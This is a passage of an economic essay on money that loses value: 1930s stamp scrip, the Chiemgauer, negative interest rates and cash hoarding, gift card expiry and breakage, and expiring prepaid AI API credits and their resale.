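American towns began to issue stamp scrip in 1932, and most changed Gesell's design in a way that defeated its purpose. *Iowa Stamp Scrip* (Warner, 2012) describes the scheme that others copied. In October 1932 Hawarden, Iowa, a town of 2,459 people, started paying unemployed men $1.60 a day for public work, $1 of it in scrip. Each time somebody spent a $1 note, they had to attach a three-cent stamp. After 36 sales the stamps had brought in $1.08, and the town redeemed the note for $1 and used the other eight cents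 for expenses.

A stamp due at each sale taxes spending. Somebody who keeps the note in a drawer pays nothing, and the more often people use it, the more they pay. A stamp due on a fixed date, as Gesell intended, taxes holding the note instead. The table compares the two for a $1 note with a two-cent stamp.

| What happens to the note in a week | Stamp due at each sale | Stamp due every Wednesday |
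|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends it | 0 cents | 2 cents |
| It changes hands once | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| It changes hands ten times | 20 cents | 2 cents |

With dated stamps, faster circulation spreads the same two cents over more sales. Fisher therefore called the dated stamp a tax on hoarding and thought Hawarden had set the wrong precedent. He telegraphed Iowa's legislature to urge that its bill letting counties issue scrip require dated stamps, but the telegram arrived after the bill had passed.

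Even the dated version charged much more than Wörgl's scrip: two cents a week on a one-dollar note, or 104% a year, against 12% in Wörgl. The charge was high because the stamps had to cover the note's full value within a year. The people who used the scrip therefore paid for the work, and the issuer got a dollar's worth of it for almost nothing.

Hawarden's scheme worked well, partly because it was famous. Journalists and delegations from other towns came to see it, spent ordinary dollars in the shops and took some of Hawarden's notes home as souvenirs, so the town never had to redeem them. The town had also issued only $300 in notes.

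Elsewhere the results were mostly poor. *Stamp Scrip* (Champ, 2008), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, draws on a 1948 thesis by Joel Harper. Harper found 95 issues by 37 cities, 8 counties and numerous business groups. Most were worth $300 to $500, and most failed. He found only two with dated stamps, which must be an undercount, since Warner lists three in Iowa alone.

Polk County, which includes Des Moines, had the largest issue and one of the worst failures. By October 1933 it had issued $125,000 in notes that each needed 50 two-cent stamps, but it had sold only $11,000 worth of stamps, enough for fewer than five sales per note. Merchants saved the scrip until they had $25 and then cashed it at a bank for 96 cents on the dollar, losing four cents on a note they could have spent by adding a two-cent stamp. The county eventually had to borrow money to redeem the scrip.

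In Pella, a town of about 3,300, scrip piled up with the merchants in the same way. The Chamber of Commerce arranged to buy it from them at 96 cents and sell it at 97, but found few buyers. People also spent notes without attaching the stamps, so the fund for redeeming them grew slowly. Pella got rid of its last notes in 1937 by asking the Chamber's members for donations.

Dated stamps made people spend. Red Oak, a town of about 5,800, required a stamp on its scrip every Wednesday, so Tuesday, normally a quiet day, became busy for its shops. But customers had passed the charge to the shopkeepers, who usually held most of the scrip when the stamps fell due. The shopkeepers were complaining within weeks, and the town retired the scrip after seven months.

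Warner thinks the best results came from a hybrid scrip that required a stamp at each sale and another if the note went unspent for a week. Rock Rapids, with 2,221 people, issued $250 of such scrip and used it for $13,500 of transactions in just over a year. Mason City issued $10,000 with a similar rule, built a road and finished with a profit of $300. That issue succeeded at least financially, although Champ writes that no issue above $2,000 succeeded.

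Mason City's scrip scheme succeeded at the expense of a few firms. Of the $10,620 in stamps sold, 49 firms bought $6,966. The school board rescued the scheme by paying teachers a tenth of their salaries in scrip. Warner reports that the notes changed hands twice a week on average, but local leaders told Harper it was barely once a week. The lower figure fits better with the total of about $500,000 of business, which works out to about 50 uses per note in 15 months.

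Small issues did better partly because a town can use only a limited amount of money that is hard to spend elsewhere. Warner suggests a limit of about 25 cents per person, since $6,000 was too much for Winneshiek County's 22,000 people. At the exchange rate Fisher gives, Wörgl's average circulation was about 17 cents per person. Wörgl may have avoided the problems of Pella and Polk County because it had so few certificates in circulation.

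### The national scheme that Congress rejected

A national issue would have removed the problem of shops refusing scrip. Senator John Bankhead proposed one in February 1933 as an amendment to an unemployment relief bill, and Fisher prints the text. The Treasury would issue up to $1 billion in $1 certificates, each needing a two-cent postage stamp every Wednesday for a year. The certificates would be legal tender, and any post office would redeem a fully stamped one for $1. The Treasury would stop issuing them once wholesale prices recovered to 80% of their 1926 level.

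Congress did not pass the relief bill. Bankhead and Representative Samuel Pettengill then proposed the scheme in separate bills, and Bankhead tried again in the next Congress, without success. Champ says the original proposal never came to a vote. By then federal relief money had begun to reach the towns, and few people wanted scrip when they could have dollars.

### The Chiemgauer

Most of these schemes lasted less than two years, during a depression. The Chiemgauer, a regional currency in a prosperous part of Bavaria, has run since 2003. Christian Gelleri, a schoolteacher, founded it with six of his students to raise money for a sports hall and support local businesses.

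One Chiemgauer costs one euro. Until 2015 it lost 2% every quarter, or 8% a year. The charge is now 6% a year and starts only after 90 days. Holders of paper notes pay 3% every six months for a sticker. The electronic version deducts the charge daily, so its users can't avoid it by skipping a stamp, as people did in Pella. The cryptocurrencies Freicoin and Circles also build demurrage into their software.

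Consumers can buy Chiemgauer but cannot change them back. Businesses can change them back for a 5% fee, of which 3 percentage points go to a local non-profit. The following table shows how the currency grew. The average balance is the money supply divided by the number of users, including businesses.

| | 2006 | 2010 | 2015 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money supply | €119,000 | €495,000 | €787,000 | €1,077,000 |
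| Users | 1,735 | 3,049 | 3,922 | 3,766 |
| Businesses | 540 | 602 | 561 | 416 |
| Average balance | €69 | €162 | €201 | €286 |
| Yearly turnover | €1.27 million | €5.00 million | €7.61 million | – |
| Velocity compared with the euro | 2.4 times | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | – |

Chiemgauer balances stayed small, but they quadrupled despite the demurrage charge. The charge was probably not the main reason they stayed small. Consumers who cannot get their euros back have good reason to buy only as many Chiemgauer as they expect to spend, and would probably do so even if the currency kept its value.

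The same doubt applies to velocity. Chiemgauer circulate two to three times as fast as euros, but people keep savings in euros and use Chiemgauer almost entirely for shopping. Money set aside for shopping moves faster than savings in any currency. The published velocity also fell from 6.4 a year in 2006 to 4.3 in 2015, although the charge stayed the same, so other things evidently affect it as well. (Dividing turnover by the money supply gives about ten in both years, so the published figure presumably leaves out some transactions.)

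The non-profits' income, which was €65,600 in 2015, gives a rough idea of how much money businesses take out. If all of it came from their 3% share on exchanges, businesses changed about €2.2 million back into euros that year, equal to 29% of turnover and nearly three times the money supply. The true figure is probably lower, because customers can also donate when they buy Chiemgauer. The same calculation for 2006 gives 44% of turnover.

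Even by the upper estimate for 2015, less than a quarter of the Chiemgauer stock in Bavaria left each month, compared with nearly all of the stock in Wörgl. The fees probably explain part of the difference. Under the original terms, the 5% fee for changing Chiemgauer back was cheaper than the charge for holding them only if a business expected to hold them for more than seven months. In Wörgl, the fee broke even after two months. Fifty-four percent of the Chiemgauer businesses change nothing back and spend all their Chiemgauer within the network.

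### Decay or limited acceptance?

All these currencies remained tiny, but the charge on holding them does not seem to be the main reason. The Chiemgauer's money supply grew sixfold while the currency was losing 8% of its value a year. Since then the number of users has levelled off and over a quarter of the businesses have left, even though the charge is now lower. Gelleri blames the law, which requires businesses to pay taxes and wages in euros, even if their staff would accept something else. A shop with more Chiemgauer than its suppliers will take can therefore do little except pay the 5% fee to convert them to euros and leave.

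Wörgl had neither problem, since the town paid wages in certificates and accepted them for taxes. American local governments in the 1930s also issued notes that residents could use to pay taxes. Many of these paid interest instead of losing value. September cites a 2012 study by the historian Loren Gatch, who found that tax notes succeeded widely but unevenly, while the record of other scrip was unremarkable. Champ likewise says that many issues of scrip without stamps succeeded. This suggests that the right to pay taxes with the certificates helped Wörgl more than the monthly stamp did.

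In the 1930s some of Gesell's followers in Switzerland founded WIR, a network in which companies trade with one another on credit. By 1952 it had formally abandoned his doctrine that money should lose value, and it continued to grow. By 2009 it had 68,000 member businesses and a turnover equivalent to 1.6 billion Swiss francs, roughly 200 times the Chiemgauer's highest turnover. WIR also lends to its members and covers a whole country, so the lack of a holding charge cannot explain the whole difference. But a closed currency can evidently become large when enough businesses accept it and nobody loses money by holding it.

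Limited acceptance also explains much of why people exchanged the local currency for ordinary money. The clerks in Wörgl and the merchants in Des Moines paid more to exchange it than the next stamp would have cost them. The loss of value gave savers another reason to exchange it, but people who needed to pay a railway fare or a distant supplier would have done so even if the currency had kept its value.

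In Kenya, the Grassroots Economics Foundation has tried to control this with a flow limit on Sarafu, a community currency it runs that small traders accept from their neighbours. September, citing a 2023 study of these traders, reports that they may exchange no more than half of their Sarafu for national currency each month. A trader with 1,000 Sarafu and no new income could exchange 500 in the first month, 250 in the second and 125 in the third, leaving 125.

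The limit keeps more Sarafu inside, but it makes traders less willing to take it. Some restrict how much they accept, because customers would otherwise buy all their stock with Sarafu, and others charge higher prices in Sarafu than in shillings. Some trade then takes place in ordinary money instead, as it does when a balance cap blocks payments.

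## What did savers and firms do when interest rates fell below zero?

From 2012, five central banks charged commercial banks for keeping money with them, much as Goodfriend had proposed, but none charged for holding banknotes. Anyone could in principle avoid the charge by keeping cash in a vault. These negative interest rates were therefore a trial of avoidable demurrage, on a far larger scale than any stamp scrip. Banks in the euro area paid €8.5 billion in one year, according to Swissinfo's *Negative interest continues to hit banks*.

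| | First below zero | Lowest rate | Back to zero or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2012 | −0.75% | 2022 |
| Euro area | 2014 | −0.50% | 2022 |
| Switzerland | 2015 | −0.75% | 2022 |
| Sweden | 2015 | −0.50% | 2020 |
| Japan | 2016 | −0.10% | 2024 |

Denmark's rate was above zero for part of 2014. The ECB lowered its rate in five steps, the last in September 2019. In December 2014, the Swiss National Bank announced a charge of 0.25% to make the franc less attractive to investors (Swiss National Bank, 2014). It tripled the charge before any bank had to pay.

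The Swiss National Bank's *Monetary policy assessment of 24 September 2026* (2026) left the main rate at zero, but banks still pay 0.25% on deposits at the central bank above a threshold. In 2025, that charge applied to 15 billion francs, or 3% of the money banks kept there, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Negative Rate Applies to Just 3% of Cash Parked by Banks* (2025).

### What it costs to keep cash

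Moving money into cash means paying for a vault, insurance and guards instead of paying the bank. Let *c* be the yearly charge on a deposit and *s* the yearly cost of insuring and guarding cash, both as a share of the sum. If setting up the vault and moving the money costs a fixed amount *F*, keeping a sum *M* in cash for *T* years is worthwhile only if (*c* − *s*)*MT* exceeds *F*. The charge therefore has to be higher than the running costs, and the holder has to expect it to last long enough to recover *F*.

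The insurer Helvetia charged about 1,000 francs a year to insure 1 million francs in cash, or 0.1%, according to Bloomberg's *Cash in a Box Catches On as Swiss Negative Rates Bite* (2016). A bank that passed on the full Swiss negative rate would have charged 7,500 francs on the same sum. Holding cash therefore saved money only if other costs, such as transport, alarms and reinforced walls, came to less than 6,500 francs a year.

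Suppose guards and other running costs add 0.25% a year, which brings *s* to 0.35%, and the vault costs 200,000 francs. A firm with 10 million francs would save 40,000 a year and recover the cost in five years. A firm with 100 million would recover it in six months, if the same vault were large enough. At today's Swiss charge of 0.25%, neither firm would gain, because storing the cash would cost more than leaving it in the bank.

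The sums people asked to insure fit this pattern. Zurich Insurance told Bloomberg that it was getting requests to cover between 100 million and 500 million francs. Large banknotes also made storage easier in Switzerland, where a million francs in 1,000-franc notes fits in a small box. The ECB decided in 2016 to stop issuing its €500 note, so storing the same sum in new euro notes would eventually take two and a half times as many notes.

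The newspaper Dawn reported that the reinsurer Munich Re stored at least €10 million in cash and called the cost manageable. It also reported that Commerzbank and a few other German banks considered doing the same. Bavarian savings banks calculated that insuring cash would cost less than the ECB's charge on deposits, but Lepecq, writing for the cash-industry site CashEssentials, pointed out that their calculation left out storage, security and transport.

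These were isolated cases. The Swiss National Bank told Bloomberg in 2016 that it had seen no evidence of widespread hoarding. A company cannot easily pay wages or suppliers with cash in a vault, so such cash can replace only the bank deposits that the company does not expect to need soon.

### Who paid the charge

Most households never had to decide whether to move their money, because their banks did not charge them negative rates. Altavilla, Burlon and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Zero Lower Bound?*, explain that regulation and politics often kept banks from setting negative rates on household deposits. Most of these deposits were also small, so banks could raise account fees instead, which customers were less likely to notice.

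Companies were much more likely to pay negative interest on their deposits. Altavilla and colleagues used confidential ECB data on 202 banks from August 2007 to November 2019. Banks passed all of a rate cut on to corporate depositors within 12 months when rates were above zero, but much less when rates were close to zero. As the ECB cut its rate further below zero, banks passed on more of each cut, and financially sound banks passed on almost as much as they had when rates were positive. Weaker banks were more reluctant to charge depositors.

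Swiss banks also protected ordinary depositors, at least at first. *How Banks Respond to Negative Interest Rates* compares banks that had to pay the charge on different shares of their reserves. The more exposed banks reduced their reserves but kept deposit rates at zero or above. They made up the lost income through fees and interest, partly by making riskier loans.

Later, more Swiss banks charged wealthy customers. Swissinfo reported that Credit Suisse passed on the full charge to private clients with more than 500,000 francs in cash and to companies with more than 1 million. Clients who also had investments with the bank could hold up to 2 million in cash without being charged. A private client with 900,000 francs could avoid paying by moving half of it to another bank with a similar threshold, which is much easier than renting a vault.

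### Whether charged firms withdrew or invested

Companies stayed with the banks that charged them. Altavilla and colleagues found that deposits grew on average while rates were negative, and apparently grew a little more at sound banks, which were the most likely to charge. This was true even after allowing for the money that the ECB's bond purchases had added to the banking system.

The likely reason is that companies were willing to pay to keep their money in a strong bank, since several euro countries had just been through a debt crisis. In Keynes's terms, the liquidity and safety of these deposits were worth more to companies than the charge. The result is weaker evidence of what depositors would do if they had an equally safe and convenient alternative.

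The charge seems to have changed what companies did with spare money. Altavilla and colleagues matched companies in 12 euro countries with their main banks. Companies with a lot of cash and a bank that charged for it invested more in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and held less in liquid assets than they otherwise would have. This is close to what Gesell predicted, although his charge of 5.2% was about ten times as high as the ECB's.

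Banks that charged for deposits had cheaper funding and lent more, but companies with little cash did not, on average, invest more. They added to their cash reserves as insurance against future trouble. Because these companies had little cash for the banks to charge for, their different response suggests that the charge itself, and not just easier credit, encouraged cash-rich companies to invest.

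### The demand for 1,000-franc notes

If many savers had switched to cash to avoid the Swiss charge, demand for large banknotes should have jumped after January 2015. The value of Swiss notes in circulation rose from about 41 billion francs in mid-2008 to 91 billion in June 2022, according to *Introductory remarks by Martin Schlegel* (Schlegel, 2022), a statement from a Swiss National Bank news conference. It grew by about 6% a year, compared with 2.5% in the previous two decades. Schlegel attributed the growth partly to low and negative interest rates and partly to the financial crisis and the pandemic.

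Much of the hoarding had begun long before the charge. In *The demand for Swiss banknotes*, Assenmacher, Seitz and Tenhofen (2019) used several methods to estimate how many notes people were hoarding, such as comparing how quickly different notes wore out. They concluded that people hoarded between 80% and 90% of 1,000-franc notes in 2017. The share had already risen noticeably around 2000, and again by less early in the financial crisis, when Swiss rates were still positive.

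The clearest sign that interest rates affected how much cash people held is that they returned about 10 billion francs in notes as rates rose between June and October 2022. Of this, 7.7 billion was in 1,000-franc notes. The rise in rates had no effect on demand for small notes, which people use for shopping. By the end of 2023, circulation had fallen to 76.3 billion francs, according to the Swiss National Bank's *Annual Report 2023*.

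That was about 14 billion less than at the end of 2021. The drop is a useful rough measure of how much money had left the banks because of low rates, and it equals only about 2% of the 651 billion francs that Swiss banks then had at the central bank. The true figure could be higher, because some people who had withdrawn cash to avoid the charge may have kept it. It could also be lower, because some people probably returned notes because banks had begun to pay interest, and would have kept them if rates had only risen to zero.

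### Exempt tiers and the Swiss cash rule

Central banks could also reduce banks' incentive to withdraw money by charging for only part of a balance. The Swiss National Bank exempted 20 times a bank's minimum reserve requirement, with a minimum exemption of 10 million francs. A bank with a requirement of 50 million francs could therefore keep 1 billion free of charge. If it held 1.2 billion, it would pay 0.75% on the remaining 200 million, or 1.5 million francs a year, which is 0.125% of the whole balance.

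An exempt tier is a soft balance cap. Holders can keep what they need for everyday payments free of charge and can pay to hold more. The charge on each franc above the exemption is still high enough to affect what they do with it. In the example, the bank would save 0.75% on any part of the 200 million that it could pass to somebody else.

Banks soon began to trade their unused exemptions. Bloomberg reported that banks below their threshold took in other banks' money for a fee, much as Chinese savers paid strangers for unused currency quotas. This did not defeat the purpose of the Swiss charge, because the central bank wanted rates between banks to fall. The same trade would be a loophole for an operator who wanted to limit how much each holder kept.

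A bank could most obviously try to avoid the negative rate by turning its balance into banknotes and keeping them in its vault. The Swiss National Bank prevented this by reducing a bank's exemption by one franc for every franc its cash holdings rose. If the bank in the example moved 200 million francs into its vault, its account would fall to 1 billion and its exemption to 800 million. It would still pay 1.5 million francs a year, plus the cost of guarding the notes.

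The central bank measured the increase by comparing a bank's average cash with what it had held in the corresponding month before the charge began. Banks could therefore stock up on cash for Christmas as usual. A bank that reduced its cash got a larger exemption.

The rule covered notes that banks kept but not notes that their customers withdrew, so a pension fund could put cash in its own vault without reducing anyone's exemption. Dawn reports that one Swiss pension fund tried to withdraw a large sum for this purpose, but its bank refused. Large depositors therefore could not always count on being able to withdraw their money as cash.

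The exemptions also became more generous. Swiss banks paid nearly 2 billion francs in negative interest in 2018 (Revill and Gruber, 2019, *SNB raising negative rate threshold may halve burden on banks*), and the central bank raised the exemption threshold in September 2019. Fuster and Schelling found that banks whose exemption grew the most tended to increase their deposits at the central bank. They raised the money by borrowing from other banks and taking in more customer deposits. Those that could not easily borrow from other banks relied more on customer deposits and charged negative rates on a smaller share of them.

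### Making cash lose value too

Exemptions and storage costs can keep people from avoiding a charge by switching to cash only if the charge is fairly small. Assenmacher and Krogstrup (2018) therefore worked out, in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Monetary Policy with Negative Interest Rates*, how a central bank could run the kind of system that Buiter, Agarwal and Kimball had proposed, in which cash loses value against electronic money.

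In one example, the central bank charges 3% a year on reserves and changes the price of cash every day. After a year, 100 units of electronic money buy about 103 in cash, and somebody who deposits 100 in cash gets about 97 in electronic money.

The central bank has to use the same exchange rate for withdrawals and deposits. If banks got only 100 in cash for 100 in electronic money and then lost 3% when they returned it, they would try to pass notes among themselves and avoid the central bank. The central bank also cannot end the scheme by restoring the old price overnight, because anyone who expected that would withdraw cash beforehand and make a quick 3% profit. It has to wait until interest rates are positive and let cash gain value at the same rate. In the example, a year at 3% restores the original price.

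The harder problems arise outside the banks. Shops might accept notes at face value while the gap was small, as many already absorb the cost of card payments, but Assenmacher and Krogstrup guess that this would stop at around 3%. Prices and wages would have to be set in electronic money. If people still thought in cash, their bank balances would seem to gain value, which could cancel out the effect of the negative rate.

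Old contracts are also a problem, since a borrower who owes 100 francs would prefer to repay in notes worth 97. Kimball suggested that cash should no longer be legal tender, but the public has no access to central bank reserves, so people would have no legal tender unless the central bank issued an electronic form of it.

No central bank has tried this, and none has set its main rate below −0.75%. In 2016, according to Bloomberg, economists thought the Swiss rate could go as low as −1.25%, but the Swiss National Bank never tested that estimate. The small amount of flight therefore shows how people respond to a charge close to the cost of avoiding it. In Wörgl, where the charge was 12% a year and cashing in notes cost a single fee of 2%, people cashed in nearly the whole stock of notes every month. At a charge of 3%, the firm with 10 million francs would recover the cost of its vault in about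 nine months instead of five years.

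## What happens when gift cards, points and prepaid credits expire?

Negative interest rates cost depositors less than 1% a year, and few moved their money into cash to avoid the charge. A €50 voucher, by contrast, keeps its full value until it expires, when the holder loses all €50. Anyone who spends it in time loses nothing, so the loss falls on people who forget, keep putting it off or have no use for what the voucher buys.

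How much expiry limits a balance depends on when the expiry period starts. If each payment onto a card expires a year after the customer made it, the balance never exceeds a year's payments. If every new payment restarts the period for the whole card, a customer who keeps topping up loses nothing and the balance can grow without limit. In both cases customers have different deadlines, unlike in a market where every unit expires on the same date.

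### How unspent credit becomes income

A shop that sells a $50 gift card owes the customer $50 worth of goods, so it records a liability and doesn't record a sale until the customer uses the card. Some customers never do. Accounting rules let the shop estimate this unspent amount, called breakage, and count it as income gradually, as customers spend the rest, without waiting for any card to expire. Suppose a shop sells $100,000 worth of cards and expects customers never to spend 5% of it. Once they have spent $47,500, half of the $95,000 the shop expects them to use, it also counts half of the expected breakage, $2,500, as income.

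Starbucks (2025) reported breakage of $200.4 million in its own stores and $22 million in licensed stores for the year to September 2025, which together equal 12% of that year's net earnings. This percentage somewhat overstates the importance of breakage, because breakage is measured before tax and earnings had halved since the previous year, when the share was 5.5%.

Starbucks cards in the United States never expire and carry no service fees, so most of this income probably comes from lost or forgotten cards. Its loyalty points, called Stars, expire, usually after six to twelve months. Starbucks allows for unused Stars when it first estimates their value, so the breakage figures cover only cards.

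The next table shows how the amount Starbucks owed its customers changed over the year. It comes from *Deferred Revenue* (2025), a note to the same accounts.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Owed to customers at the start | 1,718.7 |
| Loaded onto cards or earned as Stars | +15,245.8 |
| Redeemed, or counted as breakage | −15,199.5 |
| Other changes, mainly exchange rates | −13.3 |
| Owed to customers at the end | 1,751.7 |

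A dollar stays in Starbucks' system for about six weeks, calculated by dividing the average amount owed by the yearly outflow. If customers kept loading money at the current rate and spent none of it, a five-year expiry would let them build up $76 billion, more than 40 times what they actually hold. The total stays small because people soon spend the money on coffee, and a long deadline does almost nothing to limit it. To reduce it much further, Starbucks would have to set a deadline of weeks, which would annoy a lot of customers.

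Breakage came to about 1.5% of the value customers loaded or earned. Even this small share gives an issuer a reason to want customers to forget their balances. An operator that uses expiry only to keep balances small has the same conflict of interest if it sells the credits, because it already has the customers' money when the credits lapse. To avoid profiting, it would have to refund the money or give it away.

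### The five-year minimum

The research firm TowerGroup put the value of unused American gift cards at $8 billion in 2006, according to Bott in the Huntington News, a student newspaper. Consumer groups campaigned against short expiry dates, which they saw as a way to take money from people who forgot to use their cards. The National reports that Washington, DC, sued AT&T over unused minutes on prepaid phone cards, arguing that they were unclaimed property and the money should go to the government. Starbucks also has to allow for unclaimed property laws when it estimates breakage.

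Congress set national limits on gift card expiry in the Credit CARD Act of 2009. Under the Federal Reserve's (2010) rule implementing the Act, a gift card cannot expire until at least five years after the shop issues it or the customer last adds money. Somebody who tops up a card every few years can therefore keep the whole balance indefinitely.

The rule also restricts inactivity fees, which are a form of demurrage. An issuer can charge one only if the customer has not used the card for at least a year, can charge at most one a month, and must disclose the fee clearly. None of these conditions limits the size of the fee. A $2.50 monthly fee would empty an unused $25 card in less than two years, long before the card could legally expire.

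The federal act leaves in place any state law that protects consumers better, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. Australia's 2019 rules set a minimum of only three years before a card expires but ban most fees charged after the sale, so a card there generally keeps its full value until it expires.

The American rule has large gaps. A guide from Wisconsin's consumer protection agency, DATCP, lists exceptions for phone cards, loyalty cards and reloadable cards not marketed as gifts. Cards that a shop gives away as a reward or promotion can expire after a year. This makes some sense because customers get loyalty points as a bonus but pay for gift cards in full. The same reasoning doesn't justify the exception for phone cards, which customers also pay for in advance.

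### Why a longer deadline can lead to more waste

People may be less likely to use a gift certificate when they have longer to do so. In *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, Shu and Gneezy (2010) gave 64 students certificates for cake at a café. Ten of the 32 students who had three weeks to use the certificate redeemed it, compared with two of the 32 who had two months. If the deadline made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

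People expected the opposite. Those with a longer deadline liked it better and thought they were more likely to use the certificate. According to the summary in CUBIC's *Someday Never Comes*, people put off pleasant things because they expect to have more time later. It also describes a similar result with free cinema tickets, in which people with more tickets procrastinated more. Visitors who spent two weeks in a city saw more of its sights, on average, than people who had lived there for a year.

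Larger sums may be more likely to go unused. Shu told the radio programme Marketplace (2010) that people would be more likely to save a $100 certificate than a $25 one, because they keep special certificates for special occasions. If so, a designer can't count on expiry to remove mostly small, forgotten balances.

The café experiment was small, and people probably take less care of a certificate for free cake than of credit they have paid for. It also compared deadlines of weeks and months, so it provides little evidence on whether five years is better than one. Even with the short deadline, 22 of 32 students let their certificates lapse. Short deadlines can therefore keep the stock of unspent credit small and increase the share that people use, while many holders still lose everything they had.

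### How much of the spending is new

Governments sometimes hand out vouchers that expire to get people to spend during a recession. The number of vouchers used is a poor measure of success, because someone can buy the week's groceries with a voucher and leave the grocery money in the bank. To measure the added spending, researchers have to track what people do with their other money.

Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025), in *Five Facts about MPCs*, ran a randomised trial in France. (MPC stands for marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra money that people spend.) They gave households prepaid debit cards worth €300 and tracked spending from both the cards and the households' main bank accounts. One group could keep the money indefinitely, and a second lost anything left after three weeks. A third paid a charge of 10% of the remaining balance each week, which would reduce an untouched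 €300 to €219 after three weeks and to almost nothing after a year. This was much higher than the 5.2% a year that Gesell had proposed.

Within a month, households with unrestricted cards had increased their total spending by €69, or 23% of the transfer, compared with €183, or 61%, for those whose cards expired. The deadline therefore added about €114 of spending per card. The other €117 on an expiring card either lapsed or paid for things people would have bought anyway, which left them with more of their own money.

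Somebody who normally spends €300 on groceries in three weeks can pay with the card and save €300 of ordinary income. The deadline then has no effect on how much they spend in total, and the value ends up in a bank account where it never expires. They break no rule and need no buyer for the card, so a ban on selling it would not prevent this form of leakage. An operator could only make it harder by limiting purchases to things people would not otherwise pay for.

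Few households made full use of this method. Boehm and colleagues found that people with expiring or shrinking cards often paid by other means even when the card had enough money on it. They seem to have treated the card as separate from the rest of their money, which is also the best explanation for the extra spending. Even households with plenty of savings spent a lot of the transfer. A payment program could easily be set to use the expiring balance first, and people who relied on one would probably do less extra spending.

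The money came from researchers, so the trial shows how people treat an unexpected gift on an ordinary debit card. A government voucher that only some shops accept, or credits that people had earned, might have a different effect.

### Prepaid credits for AI services

The largest AI companies sell prepaid credits for their APIs, which let customers' own software use the companies' models, and these credits usually last one year. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* states that credits expire a year after purchase and cannot be extended or refunded. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* gives the same terms. Unused credits for Google's Gemini API also expire after 12 months, but according to Google's *Billing*, customers who qualify to pay after use get a refund of their remaining credits when they switch.

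Because the year runs from each purchase, topping up does not extend the life of older credits. A customer can never hold more than the last year's purchases, plus any free credits. Two of the companies also cap balances. OpenAI bases each customer's cap on their usage and payment history, much as e-money providers base limits on how much they know about a customer. Google's cap is $5,000.

Anthropic will soon extend expiry to the credits that individual subscribers buy to keep using Claude after reaching their plan's limits. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, these credits will generally last 12 months, with different terms in some countries, unless they were bought before 7 December 2026, in which case they never expire. Some plans also include free API credits that expire at the end of every month. Anthropic's billing system spends these before purchased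 credits, so customers do not have to remember which will expire first.

Some customers have lost substantial sums. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *$1,060 in Prepaid API Credits Expired Without a Single Notification*, a business owner reports finding a zero balance after making five purchases over the previous year. Support staff replied that OpenAI does not guarantee reminders and that there was no way to appeal. In another thread, *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, two more people report losing over $1,000 each. These complaints show that business customers forget too, though not how common such losses are. Anthropic promises to email individual subscribers before their credits expire.

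Customers can mostly avoid the problem with automatic reloading, which all three companies offer. A firm that spends $300 a month could buy $100 whenever its balance falls to $50. It would never hold more than about $150, and would use up each purchase within weeks. Keeping a small balance is very little trouble, because nobody has to refill the account by hand.

### How expiring value gets out

Suppose someone has a $100 electronics shop gift card that expires tomorrow, but needs nothing from the shop. They could sell the card for, say, $70, which would keep the credit in the system with a new holder who has to spend it by tomorrow. Or they could buy headphones for $100 and sell them unopened for $80. The shop's records would then show an ordinary sale, with no sign that the customer wanted cash instead of headphones.

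AI companies try to prevent resale by forbidding it. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), customers may not transfer or sell credits, paid or free. Google's *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms* also prohibit transfer and sale. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) prohibit even gifts, and a customer who tries to sell credits can lose them and the account.

A market in unused credits has developed anyway. Matt Lenhard of the security company Vectoral contacted several brokers who buy credits from startups and resell them. His *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026) describes one who claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day. This broker gave buyers a web address where their software could send requests, and billed them after use. A technical block on transfers would not stop such a sale, because the broker sells the use of the credits, which never leave the original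 account.

A startup founder forwarded Lenhard another offer of access to OpenAI and Anthropic models at 40% to 50% below the official price. A startup that sells its credits presumably gets less than buyers pay, because the broker needs a profit. Suppose a startup has $60,000 in credits that it cannot use before they expire. If a broker resells them at 45% off and keeps a third of the proceeds, the startup gets $22,000 instead of nothing.

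Startups often have more credits than they need because they got them free. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* reports that Google Cloud gives startups up to $500,000 in credits, and that Microsoft and Amazon make similar offers. A recipient has little to lose by selling free credits cheaply, except its account with the provider. An operator who issues free credits to get a market started should therefore expect recipients to sell what they cannot use.

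Much larger discounts are available from Chinese "relays", which pass customers' requests on to American models. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026), Lenhard found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest one. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $65. Expiry cannot explain a price that low, since legitimate owners would seldom accept 2% of their credits' value months before the deadline. Lenhard links much of this trade to fraud, including opening large numbers of accounts to collect free credits.

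Chinese customers also have reasons to use resellers that are unrelated to unused credits. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network that illegally sells China access to the leading American models. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sold access to Claude. These resellers would have customers even if credits never expired, but expiry also lets them buy credits cheaply from owners who are about to lose them.

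## What happens when every unit expires on the same date?

Prepaid AI credits expire a year after each purchase, so only some of them are close to expiring at any time. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, every permit had the same expiry date. Permits that cost €30 in April 2006 were almost worthless about a year later.

The market covers power stations and large factories. Governments issue allowances, each of which lets the holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. After each year, a company has to surrender one allowance for every tonne it emitted. In the first phase, companies paid a penalty of €40 for each tonne they had no allowance for. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply can sell its spare allowances to one that can't.

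Companies could keep unused allowances for later years (banking) or borrow from the next year's allocation, but only within the same phase. An allowance left over from 2007 could not be used in 2008, when the second phase began.

### Why governments ruled out banking into 2008

The second phase coincided with the first binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. If companies had used old allowances to cover emissions in 2008, those tonnes would have counted against their country's target, and the government would have had to cut emissions elsewhere, for example in road transport. Governments also had to plan the second phase in 2006, before they knew how many old allowances companies would carry over.

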